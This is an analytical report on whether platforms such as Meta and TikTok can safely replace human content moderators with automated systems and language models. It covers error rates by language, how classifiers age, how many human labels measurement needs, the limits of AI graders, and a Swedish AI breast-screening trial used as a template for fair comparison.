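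TikTok also said that 97.6% of its automated decisions in late 2025 were correct. If that rate applied to all of the roughly 105 million automated removals, about 2.5 million were mistakes. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) lists the 97.6% as precision and TikTok's recall as 93.8%. Recall should be the share of all violations that the software caught, but 93.8% is also the share of removals that were automated, so TikTok may have left out violations that nobody found.

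### Meta's contractor in Barcelona

In 2025 the Barcelona subsidiary of Telus, a Canadian company, laid off more than 2,000 people after Meta ended its contract for content moderation there. The work reportedly moved to other sites. If so, Meta may have kept its review capacity but lost the experience of the Barcelona staff, at least until their replacements learned the job.

Meta had also loosened its rules on speech in January 2025, so an increase in harmful posts in the languages the site covered could come from the new rules, the inexperienced replacements or both.

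Meta's overall prevalence figures would be unlikely to reveal such an increase. Suppose a language accounts for 1% of views, and the prevalence of hate speech is 0.1% everywhere. If prevalence in that language doubles, the overall figure rises from 0.1% to 0.101%, a change much smaller than the uncertainty in Meta's estimates. Meta would need a separate sample for each language to detect the increase.

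### Can language models replace the missing speakers?

Meta responds to concerns about smaller languages by pointing to its move from about 80 languages to those spoken by 98% of people online. These figures don't show how much coverage grew, because the first counts languages and the second counts people. The 80 languages may already have reached most people online. Saying that a system works in a language also doesn't tell readers how often it is wrong.

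Still, this is the best argument for replacing outsourced moderation. No company is likely to hire a round-the-clock team for every language, and the staffing figures show that some hire nobody for some languages. A model that understands Maltese or Irish moderately well could clearly improve moderation for TikTok's users in those languages. The argument is weaker where a company already has a capable team and proposes to close it.

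The 2026 study by Tonneau and colleagues independently tested moderation tools across eight languages, although it covers only hate speech. Native speakers labeled 30,000 randomly chosen tweets in each language, with three people reading every tweet. The researchers then ran widely used hate speech classifiers on the same tweets and scored how well each one ranked them. They used average precision, which is calculated by going down the ranked list, noting at each hateful tweet what share of the tweets so far are hateful, and averaging those shares. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores below 0.01 because hateful tweets are so rare.

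| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Best classifier's average precision | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| German | 74 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| English | 58 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.02 | 0.65 |

The last column uses a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. It covers a larger set of 45,000 tweets per language, which the labelers sorted into hateful, offensive and neutral.

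The software did worst in Turkish, the language in which people agreed most, so the Turkish tweets were not especially ambiguous to people who speak the language. English also scored below French and Spanish, so more training data doesn't always lead to better results. Some of the scores are rough. The Portuguese score, for example, is based on only 32 hateful tweets.

These classifiers are older and simpler than the language models Meta now uses. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, a large language model OpenAI released in 2025. It found most of the hateful tweets only by flagging many harmless ones too. But the test may understate its accuracy. The labelers followed Twitter's policy, which covered incitement to violence and direct attacks on protected groups, while GPT-5.1's instructions also counted "subtle or implicit negativity" as hate, so some of its apparent mistakes may have been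 correct under its instructions. The researchers also gave it each tweet alone, without examples of past decisions, which a platform could supply. Newer models would probably do better, but the test gives no reason to assume that they do equally well in every language.

For languages with less training data, the evidence consists mostly of users' and moderators' experiences. CDT, an American digital rights group, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua (CDT 2025). It surveyed 562 frequent users and interviewed moderators and company representatives, among others. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) describes platforms leaving harmful posts up and removing harmless ones in such languages. Users can report wrongly deleted posts, but surveying them can't establish how often the software makes that mistake.

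The EU now requires companies to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation for each of its 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that, for late 2025, Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 and X covered seven. TikTok gave figures by country instead, so its result for Belgium, for example, mixes Dutch and French. The companies calculate these numbers themselves, and the requirement doesn't extend to languages such as Tamil or Kiswahili.

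Translating posts for reviewers who speak another language is a cheaper substitute for a local team, but translation can change how reviewers judge a post. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* describes a survey in which people judged objectionable and neutral posts in Mandarin or in English translation. English-speaking reviewers differed from native Mandarin speakers, who read the originals, in how harmful they found the posts.

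The ranking results suggest that a smaller team could still be useful if software narrowed the search and people who speak the language made the decisions. Across the eight languages, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the classifiers scored highest. Arabic would still need at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar reduction in exposure, partly because it has more posts and partly because the software is worse at ranking them. A platform that closes its Arabic team because software has taken over the work also loses the people who could check how often the software is wrong.

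## Human labels: training and measuring automated review

Reviewers who read Arabic check how well software handles Arabic posts, and their past decisions served as its training data. A platform that dismisses these reviewers gets no new decisions to train on, and it may not notice when the old ones go out of date.

### What happens to a reviewer's decision

On a press call in August 2020, Facebook's Guy Rosen said that when a reviewer makes a decision about a post, software uses it to find identical and similar posts and learns from it to detect more of them later. He said people also need to measure and tune the software because abusers and other users keep changing how they express things. YouTube said in 2020 that human review was necessary for training its systems and "also serves as a check" on them.

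When reviewers leave, the copying of their decisions stops at once because there are no new ones. The trained software declines more slowly. It still recognizes posts like those the reviewers judged, but gets worse as new posts resemble them less. If the people who labeled the test samples have also left, the company cannot reliably measure this decline.

Language models, including the ones Meta uses for moderation, still depend on human reviewers' decisions. The Decoder reported in 2026 that Meta had recently told staff to replace Google's Gemini with its own model, Muse Spark, for this work. Meta can reuse the old decisions to train the new model, but it has to test that model separately because the model will probably make different mistakes. According to heise online, insiders complained that Meta had too few measures of the models' performance, which the company denies.

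The decisions a model learns from also matter. Meta's training data included decisions on appeals. Appeals against removals supply plenty of wrongly removed posts but no violations that the software missed. The ordinary review queue also leaves out some missed violations. If a classifier gives a new insult a low score, reviewers see it only if a user reports it. Otherwise, nobody labels it, and the classifier keeps giving it a low score. A random sample can include such posts because it is drawn regardless of score.

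A company may be able to train classifiers by replacing many human labels with cheaper ones from a language model. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared the two for detecting hate speech on TikTok. About $44 bought 530 human labels, while $29 bought 25,000 from a language model. Three of the four classifiers did better with the larger, cheaper set, and the fourth did about as well with either. But a classifier trained this way can learn the language model's mistakes, and a test that uses the same model's labels would count those mistakes as correct answers.

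### How quickly classifiers age

Concept drift is engineers' term for a change in posts or in the right decisions about them. Language can change while the rule stays the same, as when people invent a new insult. A rule change can also make old labels wrong for the same posts, as happened to some of Meta's labels when it loosened its speech rules in January 2025.

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, measured drift in about 256,000 comments sent to a large German newspaper, whose staff checked every comment before publication and rejected about 17,000. They trained one classifier on comments from November 2018 to November 2019, and another on an equal number drawn from the whole period up to June 2020. They tested both on the same later comments using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of violations caught.

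| Month tested | F1, older training comments | F1, comments from the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 |

The classifier with older training data lost 0.18 in eight months, but the one with some newer data also lost 0.12, so something besides outdated training data probably made the later comments harder to judge. The gap between the two classifiers is therefore a better measure of the value of recent labels than the 0.18 loss. It grew from 0.04 to 0.10, mostly when the pandemic filled the comments with words such as "lockdown" and "Maskenpflicht" (German for "mask mandate"). The gap may understate the value of recent labels, since only a third of the second classifier's training comments came from the test period.

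In another test, classifiers' scores fell by up to 0.31 on comments newer than their training data, but little or not at all on older ones. A company that can afford only a few new labels should therefore label recent posts.

These classifiers worked from word frequencies, so they couldn't interpret words that weren't in their training data. More advanced classifiers also perform worse over time. Justen and colleagues cite an Italian study in which the score of a classifier built on BERT, an early Google language model, fell by 0.23 in six months. According to *HALTT* (2026), such studies consistently find sharp drops over time.

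The evidence that drift makes newer language models less accurate is weaker than it first appears. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The F1 score of OpenAI's GPT-4o on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, even though its training data ran to October 2023. But hateful posts also seem to have become rarer. One small model apparently labeled every post harmless, and its scores imply that the hateful share of the sample fell from about half to 29%. F1 on hateful posts drops when they become rarer, even if the model is just as good at recognizing them. GPT-4o's 2017 scores are consistent with catching 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flagging 30% of the others. At those rates, its F1 would have fallen to about 0.63 by 2022, so drift may explain only a small part of the decline.

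The same study's experiment with new words avoids this problem. The researchers replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word that has the same meaning. GPT-4o changed its decision in 9.4% of cases, and since the meaning was the same, one of its two answers must have been wrong each time. Language models may become outdated more slowly than word-counting software, but new words can still cause them to make errors.

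### When an old test hides the decline

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the violations in a test set from January. By December, 30% of violations use new wording, and the classifier catches only 40% of those. It now catches

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%

of all violations, but it still scores 90% on the January test. The company can report steady accuracy every month while the share of violations that it misses rises from 10% to 25%.

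Even a new test can overestimate how well a classifier will perform. Engineers often set aside a random part of their labeled data for testing, so the test posts come from the same months as the training posts. In the German study, the classifier whose training data overlapped with the test period scored 0.632, while the one tested on comments written after its training data scored 0.590. The lower score is the better estimate of what a newspaper would get from software it trains once and never updates.

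Pinterest has automated much of its labeling but kept human checks. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a "golden set" of posts, chosen and labeled by subject experts, which the company uses to test both human and automated moderation. A language model then labels the much larger samples from which Pinterest estimates prevalence. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, this is about 15 times faster than human labeling, costs less than a tenth as much, and produces decisions of comparable quality. These gains let the company measure prevalence daily, but they will last only as long as experts keep adding recent posts to the golden set.

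Pinterest also avoids using its enforcement software's scores as labels. If a platform removed everything a model judged a violation and then used the same model to measure prevalence, it would measure zero, no matter how many violations the model had missed. Two different models can also miss the same violations. Meta's plan to use AI tools in measuring prevalence carries this risk unless people continue to label enough of the sample. The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* recommends regular audits of how models perform, so that companies can retrain them with human input.

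### How many labels a measurement needs

If people label n randomly chosen posts and a share p of them break a rule, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a prevalence of 0.5%, this gives:

| Posts labeled | Violations expected | 95% margin, percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | ±0.44 | 0.06% to 0.94% |
| 10,000 | 50 | ±0.14 | 0.36% to 0.64% |
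| 100,000 | 500 | ±0.04 | 0.46% to 0.54% |

With 1,000 labels, a company can't tell a prevalence of 0.5% from one of 0.8%, which would mean 60% more violations. Cutting the number of labels by 90% makes the margin of error about three times as wide. The company can still publish a figure every quarter, so readers may not notice the loss of precision unless it also publishes the margin of error.

The number of posts on the platform doesn't appear in the formula. If violations are equally common, measuring their prevalence takes as many labels in Latvian as in English. A company that allocates labelers by audience size will therefore lose useful measurements in small languages first.

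Rare violations require much larger samples. Meta's *prevalence metric* gives 0.18% to 0.20% as an example range, and a range that narrow would take about 730,000 labels from a simple random sample. For the rarest violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit. If reviewers find no violations in n posts, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n, so reviewers who find none in 10,000 posts can conclude only that prevalence is probably below 0.03%.

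Companies can reduce the number of labels they need by sampling suspicious posts more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, a method called stratified sampling. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends it for estimating the share of violations that a platform catches, because simple random sampling could be a disproportionate burden. Suppose a classifier gives high scores to 2% of views, which contain four-fifths of all violations. If the company takes a fifth of its sample from that 2%, about 3,100 labels give the same margin of error as 10,000 chosen at random. The saving shrinks as the classifier ages, because more violations turn up among the posts with low scores.

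### Correcting the machine with a small human sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a way to combine many automated scores with a few human labels:

estimate = average machine score on all posts + average of (human label − machine score) on the labeled posts

Suppose a model labels 100,000 posts from the queue of doubtful cases and flags 54% as breaking a rule. People label a random sample of 1,000 similar posts. The model flags 55% of that sample, but people find violations in 52%. The model overstates the share in the sample by 3 percentage points, so subtracting 3 from 54 gives a corrected estimate of 51%.

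The correction reduces the number of labels needed because the differences between the human labels and the model's usually vary less than the human labels do. Suppose half of the posts break a rule, and violations count as 1 and other posts as 0. The variance of the human labels is then 0.25. If the model agrees with people on 90% of posts and errs equally in both directions, the difference is 0 for 90% of posts, +1 for 5% and −1 for 5%, so its variance is 0.10. The company needs 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 40% as many labels, which means 400 labels with the correction give as precise an estimate as 1,000 without it. This assumes that the model scores so many posts that the sampling error in its own average is negligible.

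At 75% agreement, the saving disappears, and below that the correction is worse than ignoring the model. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting how much weight the machine scores get. In the example with 90% agreement, the best weight is 0.8, which raises the saving from 2.5 to about 2.8 times. With the best weight and very many machine scores, the number of human labels needed is

labels needed = labels needed without the machine × (1 − ρ²)

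where ρ is the correlation between human and machine labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out what happens with fewer machine scores. If a study would need 200 human ratings by themselves and ρ² is 0.7, it needs 100 alongside 400 machine scores, or 65 alongside 2,000. More machine scores can never bring the number below 60.

When violations are rare, a model can agree with people on almost every post and still barely reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose 0.5% of posts break a rule, and a model catches 80% of them but is wrong about half of the posts it flags. It agrees with people on 99.5% of posts, because nearly all posts are obviously harmless. But the basic correction saves no labels, and even the best weight reduces the number needed by a factor of only 1.7. A model that caught 95% of violations and was right about 95% of its flags would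 reduce that number by a factor of about ten.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a poor model reduces the saving in human labeling but doesn't bias the result. However, people must label a fair sample of the same kind of posts that the model scores, and the model must not have trained on that sample. A company therefore can't safely use last year's human labels to correct this year's model scores. The method reduces the amount of human labeling, but a company that stops labeling altogether can't use it.

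### Why a weak grader saves at most half the labels

Companies can also use an automated grader, an AI model that scores another model's outputs in place of a person. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many human labels this can save. They assume that

- every output is either right or wrong, and so is every decision by the grader;
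- people label outputs chosen at random;
- the estimate has to be unbiased, with no prior knowledge of the grader's mistakes;
- the grader's decisions are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are.

Under these conditions ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the grader can at best halve the number of human labels needed, no matter how many outputs it scores.

For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and its grader also makes 10 mistakes. At best, the grader catches all 10 wrong answers, and its mistakes are all rejections of correct ones. Half of its rejections are then false, and it reduces the human labels needed by a factor of 1.8. If it catches only five wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, the factor is 1.25. If it misses all 10, it accepts everything and gives the company no information. Because there are so few wrong answers,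 an equal number of grading mistakes can hide most of them. As the model gets more accurate, the best possible factor approaches two.

Agreement between graders and people is therefore a poor reason to drop the people. Dorner and colleagues found that GPT-4, which scored 84% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, could completely reverse the ranking of models better than itself in a partly simulated comparison, because it marked their answers wrong when they were right and it was mistaken. In the worst case, a grader that nobody corrected would need over 99% agreement to rank models a few percentage points apart. In their tests with real models, using a grader usually cut the number of human labels needed by less than half, and often by much less. The reduction was clearly more than half only when strong models graded a much weaker one.

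The proof allows larger savings when the grader is better than the model. If the grader makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the greatest possible saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of ten. That could happen where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or in moderation, where a platform has to use a cheap model on billions of posts but can afford an expensive one to check a sample. A platform that already moderates with its best model has no better grader, so the limit of two is likely to apply when it measures that model's mistakes.

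The factor-of-two limit applies to measuring a model's error rate, not to measuring prevalence. For prevalence, a good classifier can reduce the number of labels needed by much more, as in the earlier example, where the reduction was a factor of ten.

Later work has found savings by changing the proof's assumptions, but it hasn't overturned the proof. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) cut the mean squared error by up to 28% by choosing which outputs people label instead of picking them at random. That is roughly equivalent to needing 28% fewer labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the grader's rates of false alarms and correct detections into the estimate. This relies on outside knowledge of the grader, which the proof's assumptions exclude and which drift could make wrong.

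Adding more graders helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that a large panel may be worth only a few independent votes. By the standard formula, k graders whose errors have a correlation of r are worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent graders. With r at 0.5, a panel of 32 is worth about two.

### Calculating the smallest labeling team

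A company first has to decide how large a decline it wants to be able to detect. Suppose it compares two periods and wants a four-in-five chance of noticing that prevalence has risen from p₁ to p₂, using the usual 95% test. In each period, people have to label about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

randomly chosen posts. To turn this into staff, the table assumes that two people label every post and that each labels 100 posts an hour for 30 hours a week.

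| Rise to detect | Posts labeled per period | Work per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 1.0% | 4,700 | 3 person-weeks |
| 0.5% to 0.8% | 11,300 | 8 person-weeks |
| 0.5% to 0.6% | 86,000 | 57 person-weeks |

Eight people could detect a rise from 0.5% to 0.8% between one week and the next, while two people would have to compare consecutive four-week periods, so a smaller team would detect the rise later. If the company wants separate figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, it needs two people per language, or 48 in total. A weekly test will produce a false alarm about once every 40 weeks.

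Machine scores can reduce these numbers. The 11,300 posts fall to about 6,800 with the weaker model from the earlier example and to about 1,100 with the better one. Stratified sampling can also help, but a company can't multiply the two reductions together. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the correction adds less once stratification has used the same scores. The company also has to estimate the correlation from recent human labels. If it relies on an old, higher figure, it will hire too few people to detect the decline it is worried about.

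Measuring the share of violations that software misses takes the most labeling. To detect a fall in precision (the share of removals that are correct) from 95% to 92%, people need to label about 1,060 removed posts per period, which one person can do in less than two days if nobody double-checks the labels. To detect the same fall in the share of violations caught, they need about 1,060 violations, whether or not the software removed them. If 0.5% of posts break a rule, people have to label a random sample of over 200,000 posts to find that many. A company that has cut its labelers may therefore still be able to measure how often its removals are wrong, but not how much harmful material it leaves up.

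The calculation also treats human labels as correct. If labelers wrongly mark just three of every 1,000 harmless posts as violations, a true prevalence of 0.5% will appear as 0.8%, and a larger sample won't correct the error. Having a second person label everything reduces such mistakes but doubles the work. Instead, the second person could check only the posts that the first marked as violations, about 90 of the 11,300 in this case. That would remove many of the false positives and take about four person-weeks rather than eight, though it wouldn't recover any violations that the first person missed.

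## Comparing automated with human review before a cut

A company that still has its reviewers can test software against them before deciding whom to dismiss. Meta did this in 2026 and published a few of the results. Researchers in Sweden ran a stricter test in breast screening by randomly assigning women to one of two ways of reading their scans and counting the cancers each method missed.

### Meta's promise and its first results

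In March 2026, Meta promised to deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps "once we've seen them consistently perform better than our current methods". According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company first compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and keeps tracking accuracy after deployment. People would still make the final decision on appeals against account bans.

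The best early result was for adult sexual solicitation. By Meta's figures, the software caught twice as much as review teams did, with an error rate over 60% lower. Suppose the teams had removed 1,000 such posts, 100 of them wrongly. The software would have removed about 1,875, at most 75 of them wrongly. If the real results were similar, leaving the task to people would have meant more solicitation left up and more posts wrongly removed.

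Other results in the announcement are harder to interpret. Meta said AI had found 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their login details that no review team had caught. But reviewers see only what reaches their queue, so software that scans everything can find more scams without being better at judging them. Meta could also have used the software to find these scams without cutting any reviewers.

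Meta has since cited more modest averages of 13% fewer mistakes than people and 10% more violations found. These figures come from internal tests, according to heise online. If a tenth of all mistakes were in areas where AI reduced them by 60%, a 13% average would mean a reduction of only about 8% across the other areas, and mistakes could have increased in some of them.

It isn't clear how much review work Meta had already moved to language models when it ran these tests. The Decoder dates the tests from March 2026 and says that language models replaced about half of human review requests in 2025. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) dates the halfway point to June 2026. If The Decoder is right, Meta moved about half the work before it had the results it now cites, though it had reported good results in some policy areas in 2025.

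The first half may also have been easier. WYSU reported that Meta was using language models in 2025 to take posts out of the review queue when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rule. A model that handles those posts well may do worse on the ones it must take over to reach 90%.

### What Meta's averages leave out

When a model and a reviewer disagree, someone has to decide which one is wrong. Meta mentions its most experienced reviewers but doesn't say whether they were compared with the model or supplied the correct answers. If they supplied the answers, the model may have had an advantage over ordinary reviewers, because it was trained on past appeal decisions, which may have followed the experienced reviewers' reading of the rules.

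An average also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes, 80 about nudity and 20 about threats of violence, while a model makes 61 about nudity and 26 about threats. The model makes 13% fewer mistakes in total, but 30% more about threats. If a mistake about a threat does ten times as much harm as one about nudity, the model's mistakes do about 15% more harm than the reviewers' did.

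Meta has relied on people much more to enforce some rules than others. The table shows Facebook's removals of ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, as reported in Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

| Rule | Posts removed | Share removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
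| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% |
| All rules | 23.8 million | 81% |

Spam accounted for 46% of these removals, so an average over all removals would mostly reflect work that software already did. Cutting reviewers matters more for violence and incitement, where people made almost nine in ten removals. Meta has not given a separate test result for that rule.

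The 13% and 10% figures also combine all languages, so users of a particular language can't tell from them whether the software does better than the people it replaces.

Meta's regular reports offer some support for its claims. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision, the share of removals that were correct, at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at around 91% and 92% by the end of June 2026. The share of Instagram removals that were wrongful therefore fell from nearly 13% to about 8% while Meta was handing more decisions to language models.

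This makes it unlikely that the rollout greatly increased the overall share of wrongful removals, but it doesn't prove that language models caused the improvement, because the figure also covers removals by older software and by people. Meta has also reduced mistakes in other ways before. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it halved enforcement mistakes in the United States after the policy changes of January 2025.

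A precision of 91% means that about one removal in 11 is wrong. Meta has also said that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the content people produce. That figure sounds much better because it is a share of everything users post, not just of what Meta removes. With 200 billion posts, 0.1% would be 200 million mistakes.

The results for harmful posts left up are mixed. Meta credited language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook, and by about half on Instagram. Meta attributed the rise to world events. That may be right, but Meta was also cutting staff and changing its software, and had said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. The published figures aren't enough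 to separate these causes.

### Employees' accounts

Meta employees described a much worse situation to the Guardian in November 2026, speaking of "skeleton teams". Secondhand reports differ on how small the teams had become. Harrison Dupré writes that some were down to two-thirds or half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* says layoffs had cut some by half or two-thirds. A team of 12 would have eight or six people left by the first account, and six or four by the second.

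One employee had tried several times to contact particular teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder to reach someone who could help with a complicated case, even for users who knew somebody at Meta. A test that compares decisions on individual posts would not detect these changes, which employees can observe directly.

Employees are less able to judge whether the software makes more mistakes than people did, because they mostly hear about the cases that go wrong. Those who speak to a newspaper may also be unusually worried or afraid for their own jobs. Their complaint about languages other than English is plausible, given how unevenly moderation software performs, but they gave no error rates to compare with Meta's.

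Counts by outside groups have the same limitation. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase could reflect worse moderation, more political conflict, or more people knowing where to report a takedown.

Meta has blamed automation for some prominent mistakes. On October 17, 2026, it suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace reports that Meta first blamed an unusually high rate of activity, then said its security systems had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts. This mistake is little evidence about replacing reviewers, because software that looks for suspicious traffic is different from a language model that reads posts.

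In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting the campaign's posts before the October election. Meta blamed technical errors and gave the electoral court a list of measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Meta was evidently willing to add human reviewers where a mistake could affect an election and a court was watching.

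Ordinary users may find it harder to reach a person. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users can often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI. Meta promises a human decision at the final stage of an appeal, so both statements could be true if software rejects many users before they reach that stage.

The test results were also not the only reason for the layoffs. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that Meta dismissed 10% of its employees in May 2026 under a plan to reorganize the whole company around AI. Executives had explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, and called off planning for a second round in November. The promise to wait for better results applied to deploying software, and Meta still cut integrity teams as part of a general layoff.

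### The Swedish trial

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could safely reduce that work in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software estimated each woman's risk and helped the radiologists spot signs of cancer. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk scans, and two read the high-risk scans (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

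| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The main measure was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the readers missed. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept AI support only if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result just met that standard.

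In interim results, AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%, as reported in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. If a share h of scans gets two readers and the rest get one, the reduction compared with reading everything twice is

reduction = (1 − h) ÷ 2

A 44% reduction in readings implies that about 12% of scans had two readers and 88% had one. The saving could not exceed 50%, because a radiologist still read every scan. The trial therefore supports replacing the second reader for most women, but not removing radiologists altogether.

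Even without AI, a second reader improves detection. In a Danish screening program, the first reader alone found 63.7% of cancers, while two readers, with a further decision when they disagreed, found 73.9%, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. The countries and patients differ, so the Danish and Swedish figures can't be compared directly. But the Danish result suggests that the Swedish program would have missed considerably more cancers if it had dropped the second reader without adding AI. The AI appears to have more than made up for that loss.

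The size of the gain is less certain than it appears from the 80.5%. The published rates work out to about 340 cancers found by radiologists at screening in the AI group and 260 in the other, a difference of about 80. But only about 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group, and even at the favorable end of the trial's range, the reduction would be about 33. So most of the additional cancers probably would not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped some of these women, while others may have had slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed them.

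Gommers and colleagues also counted the more dangerous cancers among those diagnosed between screenings. The AI group had fewer invasive cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48). The counts are small, but both favor the AI group. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden any increase in these cancers.

### Testing people under ordinary conditions

People may work differently in a test than on an ordinary day. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, researchers gave radiologists 758 scans that had already been through normal screening. Half were from women with cancer, a far higher share than in normal screening.

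| Setting | Cancers found, of 379 | False alarms, of 379 healthy women |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 | 6 |
| Test without AI | 307 | 124 |
| Test with AI | 284 | 53 |

The radiologists in the test found more cancers but raised 20 times as many false alarms, probably because they came to expect cancer. Software gives a scan the same score whatever other scans are in the set. A company that compares software with people on a set full of violations may therefore conclude that its reviewers remove far too many harmless posts, even though they do so only in the test.

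With AI support, the radiologists raised fewer false alarms, but they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found only 16 they had previously missed. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, AI support raised the share of cancers found. A company can't predict how well software and people will work together by testing them separately, so it should test the arrangement it plans to use.

### Designing a fair comparison

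The Swedish trial answers several questions that Meta's published results leave open.

| Question | Swedish trial | Meta's published results |
|---|---|---|
| Did both methods get similar cases? | Yes, by random assignment | Not stated |
| Who decided what was a mistake? | Later diagnoses helped to reveal missed cancers | Not stated for the 13% and 10% |
| Were some mistakes worse than others? | Separate counts of more dangerous cancers | Averages only |
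| Did results differ between groups? | Results by age, breast density and cancer type | A few policy areas, no languages |
| What happened later? | Two years of follow-up | Overall precision and prevalence |

A platform can roughly compare software with its reviewers by having both independently decide on the same random sample of posts from the ordinary queue. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar arrangement in a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, where AI served as a third reader and the two radiologists could not see its results. The comparison costs least before a cut, because the reviewers are already making half of the decisions it requires.

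Experts then judge the disagreements without knowing which decision came from the software. If each decision is simply right or wrong, the posts on which both agree can't affect which method made fewer mistakes:

reviewers' mistakes − software's mistakes = disagreements the software got right − disagreements the reviewers got right

Suppose the software and the reviewers disagree on 600 of 10,000 posts, and experts side with the software on 330 and with the reviewers on 270. Experts also check a sample of the agreements and estimate that both were wrong on another 130. By this estimate, the reviewers made 460 mistakes and the software made 400, which is 13% fewer.

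That difference of 60 has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √600, or 48, so the software is probably better than the reviewers, but perhaps only slightly. In a test of 2,000 posts with the same proportions, the difference would be 12 with a margin of 21, so the software could be worse even though the headline figure would still be 13%. Meta has not said how many posts it tested.

Small languages again need their own samples, because a language that makes up 1% of the 10,000 posts would provide only about six disagreements. In the Swedish trial, screening with AI found a larger share of cancers even among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see (71.1% compared with 60%; Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). A platform could likewise check the languages and subjects it expects to be hardest, and keep its reviewers there if the software does worse.

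For most moderated posts, the correct answer depends on how someone reads the rule, and no test can settle it the way a biopsy can settle whether a woman has cancer. The choice of judges can therefore decide the result of the comparison. Experts from outside the team that built the model would be more convincing judges, especially if the company published how often they disagreed with each other. Fraud decisions are easier to check, because a victim or the owner of a copied account can often confirm what happened.

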